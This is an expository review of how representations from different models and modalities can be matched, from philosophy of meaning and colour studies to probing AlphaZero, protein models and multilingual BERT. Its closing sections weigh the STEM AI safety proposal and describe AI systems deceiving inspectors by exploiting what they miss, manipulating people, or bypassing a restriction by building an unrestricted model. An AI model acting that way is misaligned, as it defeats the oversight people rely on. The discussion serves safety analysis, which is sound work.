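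Anders Søgaard, who helped show how unsupervised dictionaries fail, nevertheless defends language models against this argument. Words that people use together tend to refer to things that occur together in their experience. Someone describing a hiking trip will probably mention mountains, trails and camping, so these words are close together in a model's embeddings and also connected in people's minds. Søgaard reports that a few known pairs are enough to map embeddings learned from text onto embeddings learned from images, and that the map also works for new words.

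Ramidi and Scharp extend the reply by giving the octopus a camera. The octopus could compute embeddings for its pictures, search for a map between them and the islanders' words, and use the map to produce an image of a coconut without having seen one.

Adding the camera concedes a good deal to Harnad, because it connects the octopus to perception. But Søgaard's reply does show that not every word needs its own connection to perception. In a simulation by Aho and colleagues, which Ramidi and Scharp cite, a learner knew which images went with some words and had to match two new words with two new images by comparing their similarities to the known ones. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

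The octopus would also have a harder task than the programs that align photographs with captions, because its pictures would show the sea floor while the messages would be about life on an island. Programs without paired data have often failed under much easier conditions. In principle, the octopus could learn what "coconut" refers to, but nobody has demonstrated anything close to it.

Ramidi and Scharp think words get their meaning from how people produced them, not from structure alone. People experience patterns in the world, and their texts and pictures reflect those patterns. On this view, two systems could have identical structures but different meanings because they arose in different ways.

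### Colour as a test case

Colour is a good test of these ideas because its structure is simple and well studied. In the inverted-spectrum thought experiment, which goes back to John Locke, two people use all their colour words the same way, but grass looks to one the way blood looks to the other. This would be impossible if structure determined experience.

If colours formed an evenly spaced circle, comparing their similarities could not reveal whether the circle had been rotated or reflected. Real colours are less regular. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so yellow is more like white and blue is more like black. If yellow and blue were swapped in someone's colour space, that person would judge yellow to be more like black, and a simple test would reveal the swap.

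Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, measured how far such irregularities go. They used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who scored how different the two colours in a pair looked on a scale from 0 to 7. The pairs were drawn from 93 colours, and the researchers averaged the ratings within each group. They also asked the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate every pair, identifying each colour only by its hex code, which specifies its red, green and blue components.

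Gromov-Wasserstein matching then compared the tables of ratings without using the names of the colours. The researchers ran it 500 times with different settings and random starts, and kept the result with the lowest mismatch, which they could identify without any known pairs. For comparison, they included two standard colour spaces, RGB, which describes colours by their red, green and blue components, and LAB, which they used with a formula designed to predict how different colours look. The table shows how well each set of ratings or distances agreed with the ratings of people with typical colour vision.

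| Compared with typical colour vision | Rank correlation (colours known) | Colours matched correctly (colours unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random matching would get one of the 93 colours right on average, or 1.1%. GPT-4 matched 85 colours correctly and LAB only four, although their correlations were similar. A high correlation is evidently a poor guide to whether the matching can be found. GPT-3.5's errors mostly paired a colour with a similar one, another case of coarse alignment.

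The result for GPT-4 suggests that human colour similarities are irregular enough to identify most colours by their relations alone. If an inverted matching had fitted better, the search should have returned it. This counts against inversions that change the pattern of similarities, but it doesn't exclude one in which every experience differs from ours while the similarities between them stay the same. As in Putnam's argument, the relations are reassigned along with the items, so no similarity judgment could reveal the difference.

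The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that matching structures imply matching experiences. If they did, GPT-4's experience of colour would be closer to that of people with typical vision than colour-blind people's experience is. GPT-4 much more likely learned from text, and perhaps from images, how people judge colours. The prompt began by mentioning people's descriptions of colours. Kawakita and colleagues could examine only the model's answers, and they leave open whether its internal representations have the same structure. They add that the participants came from an English-speaking region and that the models presumably learned mostly from English text, which may have improved the match.

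Colour-blind people can talk about colours with everyone else fairly well, although the program could match only seven of the 93 colours for them. People can share a vocabulary even when their structures are too different to match without examples, because they learned the words from examples.

### What do converging representations represent?

Similar questions arise about the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh's group. Bangachev and colleagues note that researchers do not agree on what the representations of different models are converging to. Several papers from 2026 accept that models share structure but deny that it must be the structure of an underlying reality.

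Ramidi and Scharp separate five claims that they think Huh's group conflates. The weakest is that embeddings from different sources share a structure. Three others are that this shared structure is growing, that it represents the world accurately, and that it is becoming more accurate. The strongest is that it represents reality at its most fundamental level. Ramidi and Scharp defend only the weakest claim and argue against the strongest.

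One of their examples is the word "dragon". In both English and Portuguese, its embedding lies close to those of the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents. The structure is shared even though dragons don't exist. They also mention an old experiment in which someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both in the same water. The water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one, so words like "hot" may partly describe human perception. Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that the ways people write about and draw dragons are part of reality too. That is true, but it makes the hypothesis a claim about human practices as much as about the world they describe.

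*Reality and Practice* defends a reading of this kind. It points out that the mathematics of Huh's group compares only relations between items, and that models in their theory converge on a statistic describing which observations occur together. Plato's ideal objects play no part in the calculation. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, the paper treats categories as useful groupings whose members resemble one another in overlapping ways. People connect words with images by using both in a shared physical world. Since these practices change, the structure on which models converge could change as well.

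Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use a problem raised by Jerry Fodor to ask what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. Suppose a state becomes active when a dog is present, but also when a horse is present in poor light. We want to say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken. But "dog, or horse in poor light" fits the state's causes even better, and on that interpretation there is no mistake. Comparing two models can't settle which interpretation is right, because if both models respond to horses in poor light, their structures will match perfectly either way.

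A common solution, teleosemantics, holds that a state represents whatever it has the function of detecting. In its classical form, that function comes from evolution, which would exclude language models. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which a function can also come from learning or design. They recommend finding out how the rest of a network uses a state and how that use contributes to success or failure at a task. On this view, two states could occupy the same position in matching structures and still represent different things if their networks use them differently.

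Landau and Keren also see the chance agreement that Gröger's group found between large models as a practical example of Fodor's problem. The connection is loose, because Fodor's problem would remain even if none of the agreement were due to chance.

### Which arguments threaten the matching itself?

If the relations were left open, matching would be trivial, as Newman objected, but his objection is much weaker when they are fixed in advance. Quine's rival translations would be a real obstacle wherever two matchings fit the measured relations equally well. Researchers have to check for this in each case, and they can sometimes use the principle of charity or a few known pairs to choose between the matchings.

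Putnam's cherries, Quine's rabbit stages and the inverted spectrum all leave every measured relation unchanged, so they can't make a correct matching harder to find or lead a program to a wrong one. They do show that a matching alone doesn't settle what the matched items refer to or what any experience is like. The octopus argument is also mainly about understanding, although the matching would be difficult too because the sea floor and the islands have little in common.

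Fodor's problem can have practical consequences. If the data never include horses in poor light, a state that detects dogs may look identical, in both representations, to one that detects anything dog-shaped. The matching will be correct for all the data but can fail when an input is dog-shaped but not a dog. Researchers can guard against this without solving the philosophical problem, but they have to test the match on unusual cases.

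A translator does not need a theory of meaning because, like Lewis's detective, the translator can rely on words that already have meanings. For a system that has no such words to rely on, the disputes about perception, function and naturalness remain open, however well its structure matches ours.

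## Could people map a technical model's representations onto human concepts?

People who want to interpret a technical-only model usually know what its inputs are, an advantage that a linguist facing an unknown language lacks. A chess program receives board positions, and a protein model receives sequences of amino acids. Experts can label some of these inputs with human concepts and then check whether the model's activations differ between labels. These labels are paired data, since each one links a vector inside the model to a human judgment. Without them, the mapping would have to rely on structure alone, which is much harder.

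### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network estimates the likely result of a position and the most promising moves, which a search then explores. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether the network had still come to represent concepts that human players use. They treated a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. Some of their concepts, such as king safety and the mobility of the pieces, came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with a hand-written evaluation. They programmed another 116 themselves, including forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one.

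For each concept and each layer of the network, they trained a probe on up to 100,000 labelled positions. The probe predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the layer's 16,384 activations. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero, which leaves the probe little room to work out the concept for itself. The score on new positions is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c is the true value for a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts the researchers rescaled the accuracy in a similar way, so that 85% correct answers count as 0.70.

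Early in training, Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position could barely be predicted from AlphaZero's activations. After 64,000 training steps, r² exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer on. Probes for many other concepts also improved during training, often from about 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the raw board. Self-play had evidently led the network to compute things that people also find useful. However, the test positions came from human games, so the results may not hold for positions only AlphaZero would reach.

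The probes did badly on several features of pawn structure, perhaps because the penalty on weights hides information spread over many activations. Other concepts, such as threats, were easier to predict from early layers than from late ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in another chess network, which has 270 million parameters. Probes could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The layers closest to the choice of a move may therefore be the hardest to describe in human terms, though they could still contain the information in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

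The probes' mistakes can be informative too. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was most wrong. In all 12 positions where the probe rated White much too highly, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches until an exchange of pieces is over, so its evaluation doesn't have to account for the capture in advance, whereas AlphaZero's network does. The network's nearest equivalent to the human-designed concept was thus slightly different from it.

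An accurate probe doesn't prove that the network represents the concept, because the probe could score just as well by detecting something that usually occurs with it. Researchers can investigate this by changing the activations and seeing how the output changes, as they have done with a protein model.

### Labelled features in protein and genome models

A probe can find only a concept that someone has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders, the networks that Bangachev's group used to study shared attributes, work in the opposite order: they first break a model's embeddings down into features, which people can then try to name. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied them to a small version of ESM-2, a model trained to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. At each of its six layers, ESM-2 represents an amino acid by a vector x of 320 numbers. The autoencoder approximates this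 vector as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f₁₀₂₄₀(x)d₁₀₂₄₀,

where b and the directions d are fixed, and f₁(x), for example, measures how active feature 1 is. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises activity, so only a few features are active at a time. This step uses no biological labels.

Simon and Zou then compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins with expert annotations such as binding sites and structural motifs. They measured each match by

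F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

P, the precision, is the share of the feature's active positions that have the annotation. R, the recall, would normally be the share of annotated positions where the feature is active. But one feature was active on two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was 1 but its recall was only 0.011, so its F1 was about 0.02. The researchers therefore counted a whole region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised this feature's recall and F1 to 1. With this measure, a matching feature reliably identifies part of a region but may not mark where the region begins and ends.

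The table shows the matches with an F1 above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

| | Matches in the best layer | Different concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 2,548 | 143 |
| Individual neurons of ESM-2 | 46 | 15 |
| Autoencoder features of ESM-2 with shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

With 10,240 features and 433 concepts, each layer has over four million possible feature-concept pairs, so we should expect some good matches by luck. The second set of proteins and the shuffled network make luck an unlikely explanation. The shuffled network did yield hundreds of features for particular amino acids, but the amino acids are already visible in the input.

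Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature was active on a protein that Swiss-Prot did not label as having a Nudix box, a short motif, although every other protein that strongly activated the feature had that label. Another database, InterPro, confirmed that the motif was there.

Simon and Zou also tested whether features affect the model's predictions. In collagen-like proteins, the amino acid glycine occurs at every third position, and three of the features follow this pattern. When the researchers increased these features at a single glycine, the model assigned a higher probability to glycine at a hidden position three places further on. Features that only detect glycine affected just the position where they were increased. The three features therefore influence the model's predictions, although the glycine pattern is much simpler than most of those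 in Swiss-Prot.

Other methods also find biological structure in protein models. A transformer has attention heads, which determine how much each position in a sequence draws on the others. According to the review *From conservation scores to language models*, up to 63% of a head's strongest connections were between amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review adds that this correlation doesn't prove the model relies on the structure for its predictions.

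Genome models provide further examples. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) presents a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. The interpretability company Goodfire worked with the model's developers, and its *Interpreting Evo 2* reports features for the boundaries between exons, which a cell keeps when it processes a gene's RNA, and introns, which it cuts out. Other features correspond to structural elements of the proteins that the DNA encodes, even though the model received only DNA.

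### Features and concepts without a human name

Swiss-Prot concepts accounted for less than 20% of the ESM-2 features. Some of the rest may correspond to things biologists know but the database doesn't record, and others may be artefacts of the autoencoder or patterns nobody has described.

To find out how many features could be described, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activated each feature to different degrees, along with the proteins' database entries. Claude described each feature and used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate it. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. The descriptions' accuracy depended very little on how well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Many unlabelled features therefore follow a pattern that people can put into words,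 at least as a rule for which proteins activate them.

Other researchers treat unnamed features as leads for further research. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) found features that help predict a protein's properties but have no known function, and suggest that these features may play a part in unknown biological mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports that, in nanobodies (small antibody fragments), some features associated with heat resistance pointed to amino acids that nobody had previously linked to it. Working out what a feature meant still depended heavily on experts examining it by hand.

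Chess allows a more direct test of whether people can learn a concept they lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that separate its chosen lines of play from weaker ones, and treated each direction as a candidate concept. To test whether a candidate was teachable, they trained another AI system on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that system then chose better moves in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also discarded candidates that were already well represented in human games.

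Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and took a second test with new positions. All four improved, though they did not learn every concept. The evidence is modest because there were so few participants, and practice could explain some of the improvement. But it suggests that people can learn a concept that has no existing human counterpart if they already understand the domain well enough to learn from examples.

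The 97.6% rejection rate is hard to interpret. It might mean that most of AlphaZero's knowledge is difficult to teach, or that many of the rejected directions were not meaningful concepts. Also, the filter tested whether a machine could learn each concept, and the results might differ for people.

### Do scientific models represent matter in the same way?

If a technical model and a model trained on human language represented the same things similarly, people could use the language model to relate the technical model's representations to human concepts. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of such similarity. It compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the three-dimensional coordinates of atoms as input, and others take SMILES strings, which represent a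 molecule as a line of characters (ethanol is "CCO"). The comparison also includes general language models trained on internet text.

Their main measure was a variant of CKA that counts only items close together in the embedding space. On small molecules, models that read strings and models that use coordinates had clearly related representations. Their similarity scores were lower than those between models with the same kind of input, but higher than any Huh's group had found between image and language models. Nearly all the molecules in this collection are close to their lowest-energy shape, so a list of atoms and bonds contains most of the information that the coordinates do. For proteins, sequence models and structure models were almost twice as similar as the most similar pairs of string and coordinate models for small molecules.

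When the researchers gave the general language models SMILES strings, their representations aligned strongly with those of specialised string models. They were about as similar to the coordinate models' representations as those of the specialised string models were. Two models that read the same string may agree partly because of the string itself, as the untrained networks of Usama and Chang did. The agreement with coordinate models is better evidence that a language model's representation contains some chemistry, although part of that agreement could reflect only which atoms are present.

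Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately were also more similar to the best model. On familiar materials, weak models differed from one another, and models trained on the same data tended to be alike even when their architectures differed.

The pattern changed when the researchers tested the coordinate models, most of which had learned from materials, on an unfamiliar collection of large, complex molecules. Nearly all performed poorly, and their representations narrowed to much the same limited information. Their similarity now depended more on architecture than on training data. Compared with the results on familiar materials, the models agreed less about which structures were closest to each other but more about the overall distances between structures. High similarity across a whole collection can therefore mean that several models lack the same information.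 A map from a model's representations to human concepts might also work on familiar inputs and fail on unfamiliar ones.

All these comparisons used paired inputs. The researchers gave every model the same structures and knew which embeddings belonged to the same molecule. They measured how similar the representations were, but did not try to match them without knowing the pairs. Pairs are easy to get for molecules, because anyone can enter the same molecule into a chemistry model and a language model. But the language model's embedding of a SMILES string differs from its embedding of an ordinary word such as "poison", so reaching everyday concepts would take a further step.

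### Matching scientific data without pairs

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* includes the broadest test of whether such matching is possible without pairs. Besides photographs and captions, the researchers tested 14 combinations from seven fields using GeoWarP, which matches clusters and then refines a rotation. The table orders the combinations by FOSCTTM, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The researchers calculated CKA afterwards from known pairs.

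| The two sides | FOSCTTM | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Text: two embedding models | 0.000 | 0.66 |
| Materials: two sizes of the same model | 0.001 | 0.89 |
| Brain scans (fMRI) of two people | 0.033 | 0.62 |
| Blood cells: gene activity and DNA accessibility | 0.089 | 0.90 |
| Cell lines: gene activity and DNA accessibility | 0.209 | 0.86 |
| Cells: gene activity and surface proteins | 0.225 | 0.96 |
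| Gene activity in human cells and mouse cells | 0.338 | 0.32 |
| Tissue images and gene activity | 0.369 | 0.62 |
| Mass spectra and molecular structures | 0.475 | 0.19 |
| Cell images and gene activity | 0.483 | 0.25 |
| Tissue images and MRI scans | 0.484 | 0.09 |
| Tissue images and CT scans | 0.487 | 0.05 |
| Brain recordings (MEG) and words | 0.498 | 0.01 |
| Images and spectra of galaxies | 0.574 | 0.18 |

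CKA explained 69% of the variance in FOSCTTM. The six combinations at or near chance all had a CKA of 0.25 or less, so the two sides had little geometry in common for any method to use. Gene activity and surface proteins had the highest CKA, but the quality of their alignment varied widely between runs, so high similarity did not guarantee a good result.

The blood cells are the best example here of transferring human concepts without paired data. Biologists have names for the cell types, and for 94.2% of the cells, the nearest neighbour on the other side was of the same type. Someone who knew the types on one side could have used the alignment to label the other side quite accurately. Individual cells were much harder to identify: on average, over 200 wrong candidates were closer than the right one. Both sides also came from the same sample of cells, so each type was equally common on both.

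The coarser alignments would have produced misleading labels. In a typical run with four cell lines, GeoWarP separated the lines but swapped two of them, so a biologist who transferred the names would have given both the wrong name. Between human and mouse cells, it matched nerve cells best but mostly confused two families of immune cells.

Some of the failures are weak evidence because the samples were small. The researchers had only 123 paired samples for tissue and MRI, 168 for tissue and CT, and 149 words for the brain recordings. But the method also failed on the mass spectra and the galaxies, which had tens of thousands of samples.

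Most of these tests compare one kind of measurement with another, so we learn little from them about human concepts. Only the brain recordings were compared with words, and the matches were no better than chance. ConsensusAlign also failed to match molecules with their written descriptions, although a map fitted to known pairs worked fairly well. With current methods, people trying to understand a technical model should use labels wherever they can get them.

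### Concepts about the domain and concepts about people

The human concepts that researchers have found in technical models are all about the model's domain, such as a pinned piece, a binding site or the boundary of an exon. None of these studies provides evidence for concepts about people, such as belief or promise. That is partly because the researchers didn't look for them. More fundamentally, a probe for promises has to be trained on some inputs in which a person makes a promise and others in which nobody does, and protein sequences and crystal structures can't provide such examples.

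In these studies, the closest thing to a concept about another agent is AlphaZero's representation of mate threats, where the opponent could deliver checkmate on the next move. Probes detected these threats with high accuracy, which improved from layer to layer. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network takes the opponent's possible moves into account as well as its own. But a mate threat depends only on the position and the rules, not on what the opponent has noticed or intends. A game with hidden cards would be a better test, because both chess players can see the whole board, which leaves no obvious way to distinguish what an opponent believes about the board from what is true.

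Some concepts connect a technical domain with people. For example, chemists can label molecules as toxic, and a probe might learn to predict those labels from a chemistry model's representations. The probe would then be detecting a property of molecules that tends to accompany harm to people. The model could represent that property without representing people or harm, so the probe's success would not show whether the model had those concepts.

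Matching by structure wouldn't avoid this difficulty. If a technical model has nothing that corresponds to "promise", a program that has to pair every human concept with something will pair "promise" with an unrelated item. The wrong pair might even fit the distances perfectly, as in the example of the rectangle with an extra concept on each side.

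## Could a model trained only on technical data relate its structures to human ones by itself?

Experts who map a technical model's representations onto human concepts already know something about both. Whether the model could make the connection without their help is a separate question, and it matters for safety because some researchers have proposed excluding data about people from an AI system's training so that it never learns about them in detail.

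One such proposal, STEM AI, from 2020, is to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to use interpretability tools to check that its internal activity concerns nothing else. A model that knows little about human behaviour should be much worse at deceiving people. The idea has known weaknesses. A very capable system might still pursue goals that conflict with people's, and a model that considers only technical problems could solve one by building another model without that restriction. The model also couldn't help with AI safety research, which requires some understanding of what people want, so it might speed up technology without improving anyone's ability to control it.

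In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) give more detailed reasons for caution. They imagine an AI system that designs a transit network for a new city, which people then inspect. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good, but if it has one, the design may look good only because it exploits what inspectors tend to miss. They compare the second case to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject. They also argue that a good psychological model makes manipulation easier, and that a bug in a system that knows human preferences could have worse outcomes than a bug in one that solves puzzles.

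They acknowledge that it is hard to specify a useful task without referring to people, and that a machine that proves theorems doesn't by itself bring about a future anyone wants. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer, and people who oversee a system's internal workings may teach it about themselves in the process.

These proposals would offer much less protection if a model trained only on technical data could work out human concepts by matching structures, a possibility called leakage below.

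### How one network joins languages that nobody linked

Some of the best evidence for leakage comes from language models that learned several languages at once. Google trained multilingual BERT to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia text from 104 languages, without deliberately including translations. Yet after further training on only English examples of a task, the model can often do the same task in other languages.

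Shared names, numbers and spellings are an obvious explanation for multilingual BERT's ability to transfer between languages. To test this, K, Wang and colleagues created "Fake-English" in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) by adding a large constant to the code number of every character in the English Wikipedia. The sentences keep their structure, but no piece of a word matches anything in another language. They trained each model on two languages and tested it on XNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and guessing gives about 33% accuracy.

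Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) ran similar experiments in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* and also varied how much of the network the two languages shared. The table shows XNLI accuracy in Hindi (K's group) and Chinese (Wu's group). The task examples were always in English or Fake-English.

| Languages | What the researchers changed | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
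| English and Hindi | Removed all shared word pieces | 60.1 | 59.6 |
| Fake-English and Hindi | Shuffled the word order in both | 59.6 | 43.1 |
| Fake-English and Hindi | Replaced the Hindi text with random words of the same frequencies | 59.6 | 36.3 |
| English and Chinese | Removed all shared vocabulary | 68.3 | 67.7 |
| English and Chinese | Took the Chinese text from the web instead of Wikipedia | 68.3 | 66.5 |
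| English and Chinese | Separated the embeddings and the first six of eight layers | 68.3 | 34.4 |

Sharing vocabulary hardly mattered, but sharing most of the network was essential. Wu and colleagues suggest that a network saves capacity by giving texts with similar meanings similar representations, because the same layers can then handle both languages. According to the review *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023), however, several studies found that more shared vocabulary went with better transfer, and several others did not.

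Joint training also worked despite a change of source that might have made a mapping program fail. But Wikipedia and the web both cover most subjects people write about, so this is weak evidence about whether a model could connect crystal structures with family letters.

The connection between languages was also fairly weak. When K and colleagues put the first sentence of each pair in Fake-English and the second in Hindi, accuracy was 45.7%, compared with 59.6% when both were in Hindi. They suggest the model may decide partly by matching words between the two sentences. If so, its representations of Fake-English and Hindi words were not similar enough for this to work well.

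### When identical structure is not enough

Fake-English has exactly the same structure as English, so a network trained on both has an unusually easy task. In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) looked for ways to make such a network fail. They trained a very small BERT on an English New Testament and a Fake-English copy, in which every word piece had a different number from the original. Their score averages how often the nearest match to a word or sentence is its counterpart in the other language, and the maximum is 1.

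| Change to the training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Different halves of the text for the two languages | 0.25 |
| Reversed word order in one language | 0.01 |
| Separate position vectors for each language | 0.30 |
| A much larger network | 0.58 |
| A much larger network with separate position vectors | 0.01 |

Position vectors encode each word's place in its sentence. Both languages normally share these vectors, which gives the network a link between them that doesn't depend on vocabulary.

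Reversing the word order leaves all the relations between words intact, and anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it immediately. The network still predicted hidden words about as well as before, but it never aligned the two languages. Two bodies of data can therefore share a structure in a form that a particular network can't use. Code, molecules and human prose differ in form by much more than reversed word order.

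The results for larger networks support the idea that networks form shared representations of different languages when capacity is scarce. A network with spare capacity can learn two languages separately and still predict both. Today's models are far larger, but they also learn from far more text, so it's unclear whether they have spare capacity.

The fall to 0.25 with different halves isn't entirely due to the change in content, because each language also had only half as much text and the model predicted words less well. Reversal had a weaker effect with real languages. In a larger model trained on English, German and Hindi Wikipedia, reversing the German text lowered German XNLI accuracy from 57% to 41%.

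These experiments used models that fill in hidden words. Most current language models instead predict the next word. *Bridging Linguistic Gaps* (2026) argues that doing this in one language at a time gives them no explicit signal for connecting languages, and it proposes adding translated sentences.

Models that each learned a single language can represent their languages with similar geometry. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that a rotation can map one such model's internal activity onto another's. The researchers took an English model's internal activity during a factual fill-in question, rotated it and inserted it into a German model. In most cases the German model then gave the English model's answer. However, the researchers had fitted the rotation to translated sentences, so the models did not find the connection themselves.

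### Learning from unpaired images and text

In *Better Together*, Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) tested whether one kind of data can improve a model of another kind without any pairs. They pass images and text alternately through the same network h. Each kind of data has its own encoder f, which turns it into vectors for h, and its own decoder g, which tries to reconstruct or predict the data from the result. Training minimises

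E[ℓ(g_X(h(f_X(x))), x)] + E[ℓ(g_Y(h(f_Y(y))), y)],

where x is an image, y is a text, E is the average over the data and ℓ measures the error. Nothing in the formula compares an image with a text. The two kinds of data affect each other only because both change h.

Adding unpaired text improved image classification by 0.35 to 3.6 percentage points on eight collections. The gains were larger when the researchers used class labels. With one labelled image per class, average accuracy on nine collections rose from 45.5% to 51.4%. But the images and texts then shared the same labels, and the classifier started from the average text embedding of each class, so someone had already linked the images to the texts.

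Gupta and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Suppose images and texts both depend on some shared quantities θ, and that the dependence is linear:

image = Aθ + (what only images show) + noise,

text = Bθ + (what only texts show) + noise.

Every observation of either kind can then reduce the uncertainty about θ. But the theory assumes that A and B are known. Two thermometers give a better estimate than one, but if one shows Celsius and the other Fahrenheit, you have to know how to convert the readings. A program that matches without pairs has to discover that conversion, and the theorem doesn't show that it can.

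One experiment suggests that some matching takes place. Researchers trained a network on television clips and the words spoken in them, without using which words belonged to which clip. Some units still came to respond similarly to a clip and to its words, and this similarity grew during training. However, the images and words came from the same clips, so they had a great deal in common.

When the researchers instead combined photographs of scenes with texts about cars, the benefit disappeared. With two labelled photographs per class, accuracy was 47.9% without text, 47.1% with texts about cars and 53.2% with texts about the scenes. Sharing a network is evidently not enough to improve accuracy if the photographs and texts describe different things.

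### What music and code teach a language model

Even training on sequences with no meaning can prepare a network for language. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained networks on different sequences, then froze everything except the word embeddings, which they fitted to Spanish text. They measured how well each network predicted Spanish by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, so lower is better.

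| First training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 514 |
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested pairs of numbers | 171 |
| Java code without comments | 139 |

In the nested pairs, every number occurs twice and the pairs close like brackets, as in 7 2 2 9 9 7. Pairs that cross, as in 7 2 7 9 2 9, worked just as well. The numbers refer to nothing, so the network can't have learned any meaning from them. It probably learned to keep track of an earlier item until a later one completes it, which also helps with making a verb agree with a distant subject. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) offers a similar explanation for music, where a theme returns after a long development.

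The networks learned about individual Spanish words from the Spanish text itself. Music and code had taught them only how to connect one item with another. Gupta and colleagues went in the other direction, from language to images, by starting an image classifier from BERT's weights. It learned better than one that started from scratch. They credit BERT's knowledge of meaning, but a general ability to connect items could also explain the improvement.

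A model trained only on technical data would therefore probably learn human language faster than an untrained network if given enough text. This is an inference from much smaller models, and it gives no reason to think the model would have learned what "grief" means before training on that text.

### Why one side is not enough

All the methods for matching without pairs, from Gromov-Wasserstein matching to back-translation, use samples from both sides. Even the single-pair theorem of Shrestha and colleagues assumes unpaired data from both. Multilingual BERT and the networks that learned from images and text were also trained on data from both sides.

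A model trained only on technical data has no human structures to match its own against. It is like Carnap's reader with an unlabelled railway map and no second map to supply the station names.

Goldwasser and colleagues' theory of whale translation still depends on human text, although it needs no sample of matching target text. The language model that evaluates its translations has been trained on a great deal of human writing.

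This argument is an inference from how the methods work, and no experiment has tested it on a large model trained only on technical data. It applies only to matching, so it doesn't rule out that a very capable model could deduce something about people by ordinary reasoning, as an astronomer can infer a planet from the motion of a star. What a model could achieve in practice depends on whether and when it receives human data.

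### If the model never receives human data

Suppose a model learns only from simulated physics and automatically generated mathematics, and never exchanges a message with a person. Kumar and Garrabrant write that a similar system, an AI trained in a virtual world generated by a program, seems much less likely to develop models of people.

A model trained only on technical data would still have some common ground with us, since gravity, heat and prime numbers are the same for both. People with labelled examples might find those concepts in its representations, but the model couldn't find the correspondence by itself. For example, it might represent ethanol much as a chemist does but have no information that people drink it.

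One accidental pair would change very little. If the comment "this is why balloons burst" appeared once in the data beside the gas law PV = nRT, the model could associate those words with the formula. But it would have no other sentences about balloons, so it could not relate the comment to a wider body of human language. A few pairs were valuable in the single-pair theorem and the caption experiments because they came with large amounts of unpaired data on both sides.

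The known methods therefore predict no leakage for a model with no human data. The remaining risk is that the model infers something general about its makers, for example from the choice of problems, although if people chose the problems, the data already contain a trace of them.

### If the model meets human text only in use

A more realistic technical-only model would answer people's questions after training, which would give it a small sample of human data. If developers also trained it on those conversations, the multilingual experiments would become relevant, because both kinds of data would shape the same network. If its weights stayed fixed, it would have to make any connection between the two while reading the conversations.

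A model trained only on technical data would face human text much as we face whale calls. It would have the texts and could use its technical knowledge to judge whether a proposed translation makes sense. The theory of Goldwasser and colleagues doesn't rule out success here, but it assumes that the correct translator is among those considered and that every text has a translation. The second assumption would fail for a chemistry model, which has a counterpart for a question about boiling points but not for a letter of apology.

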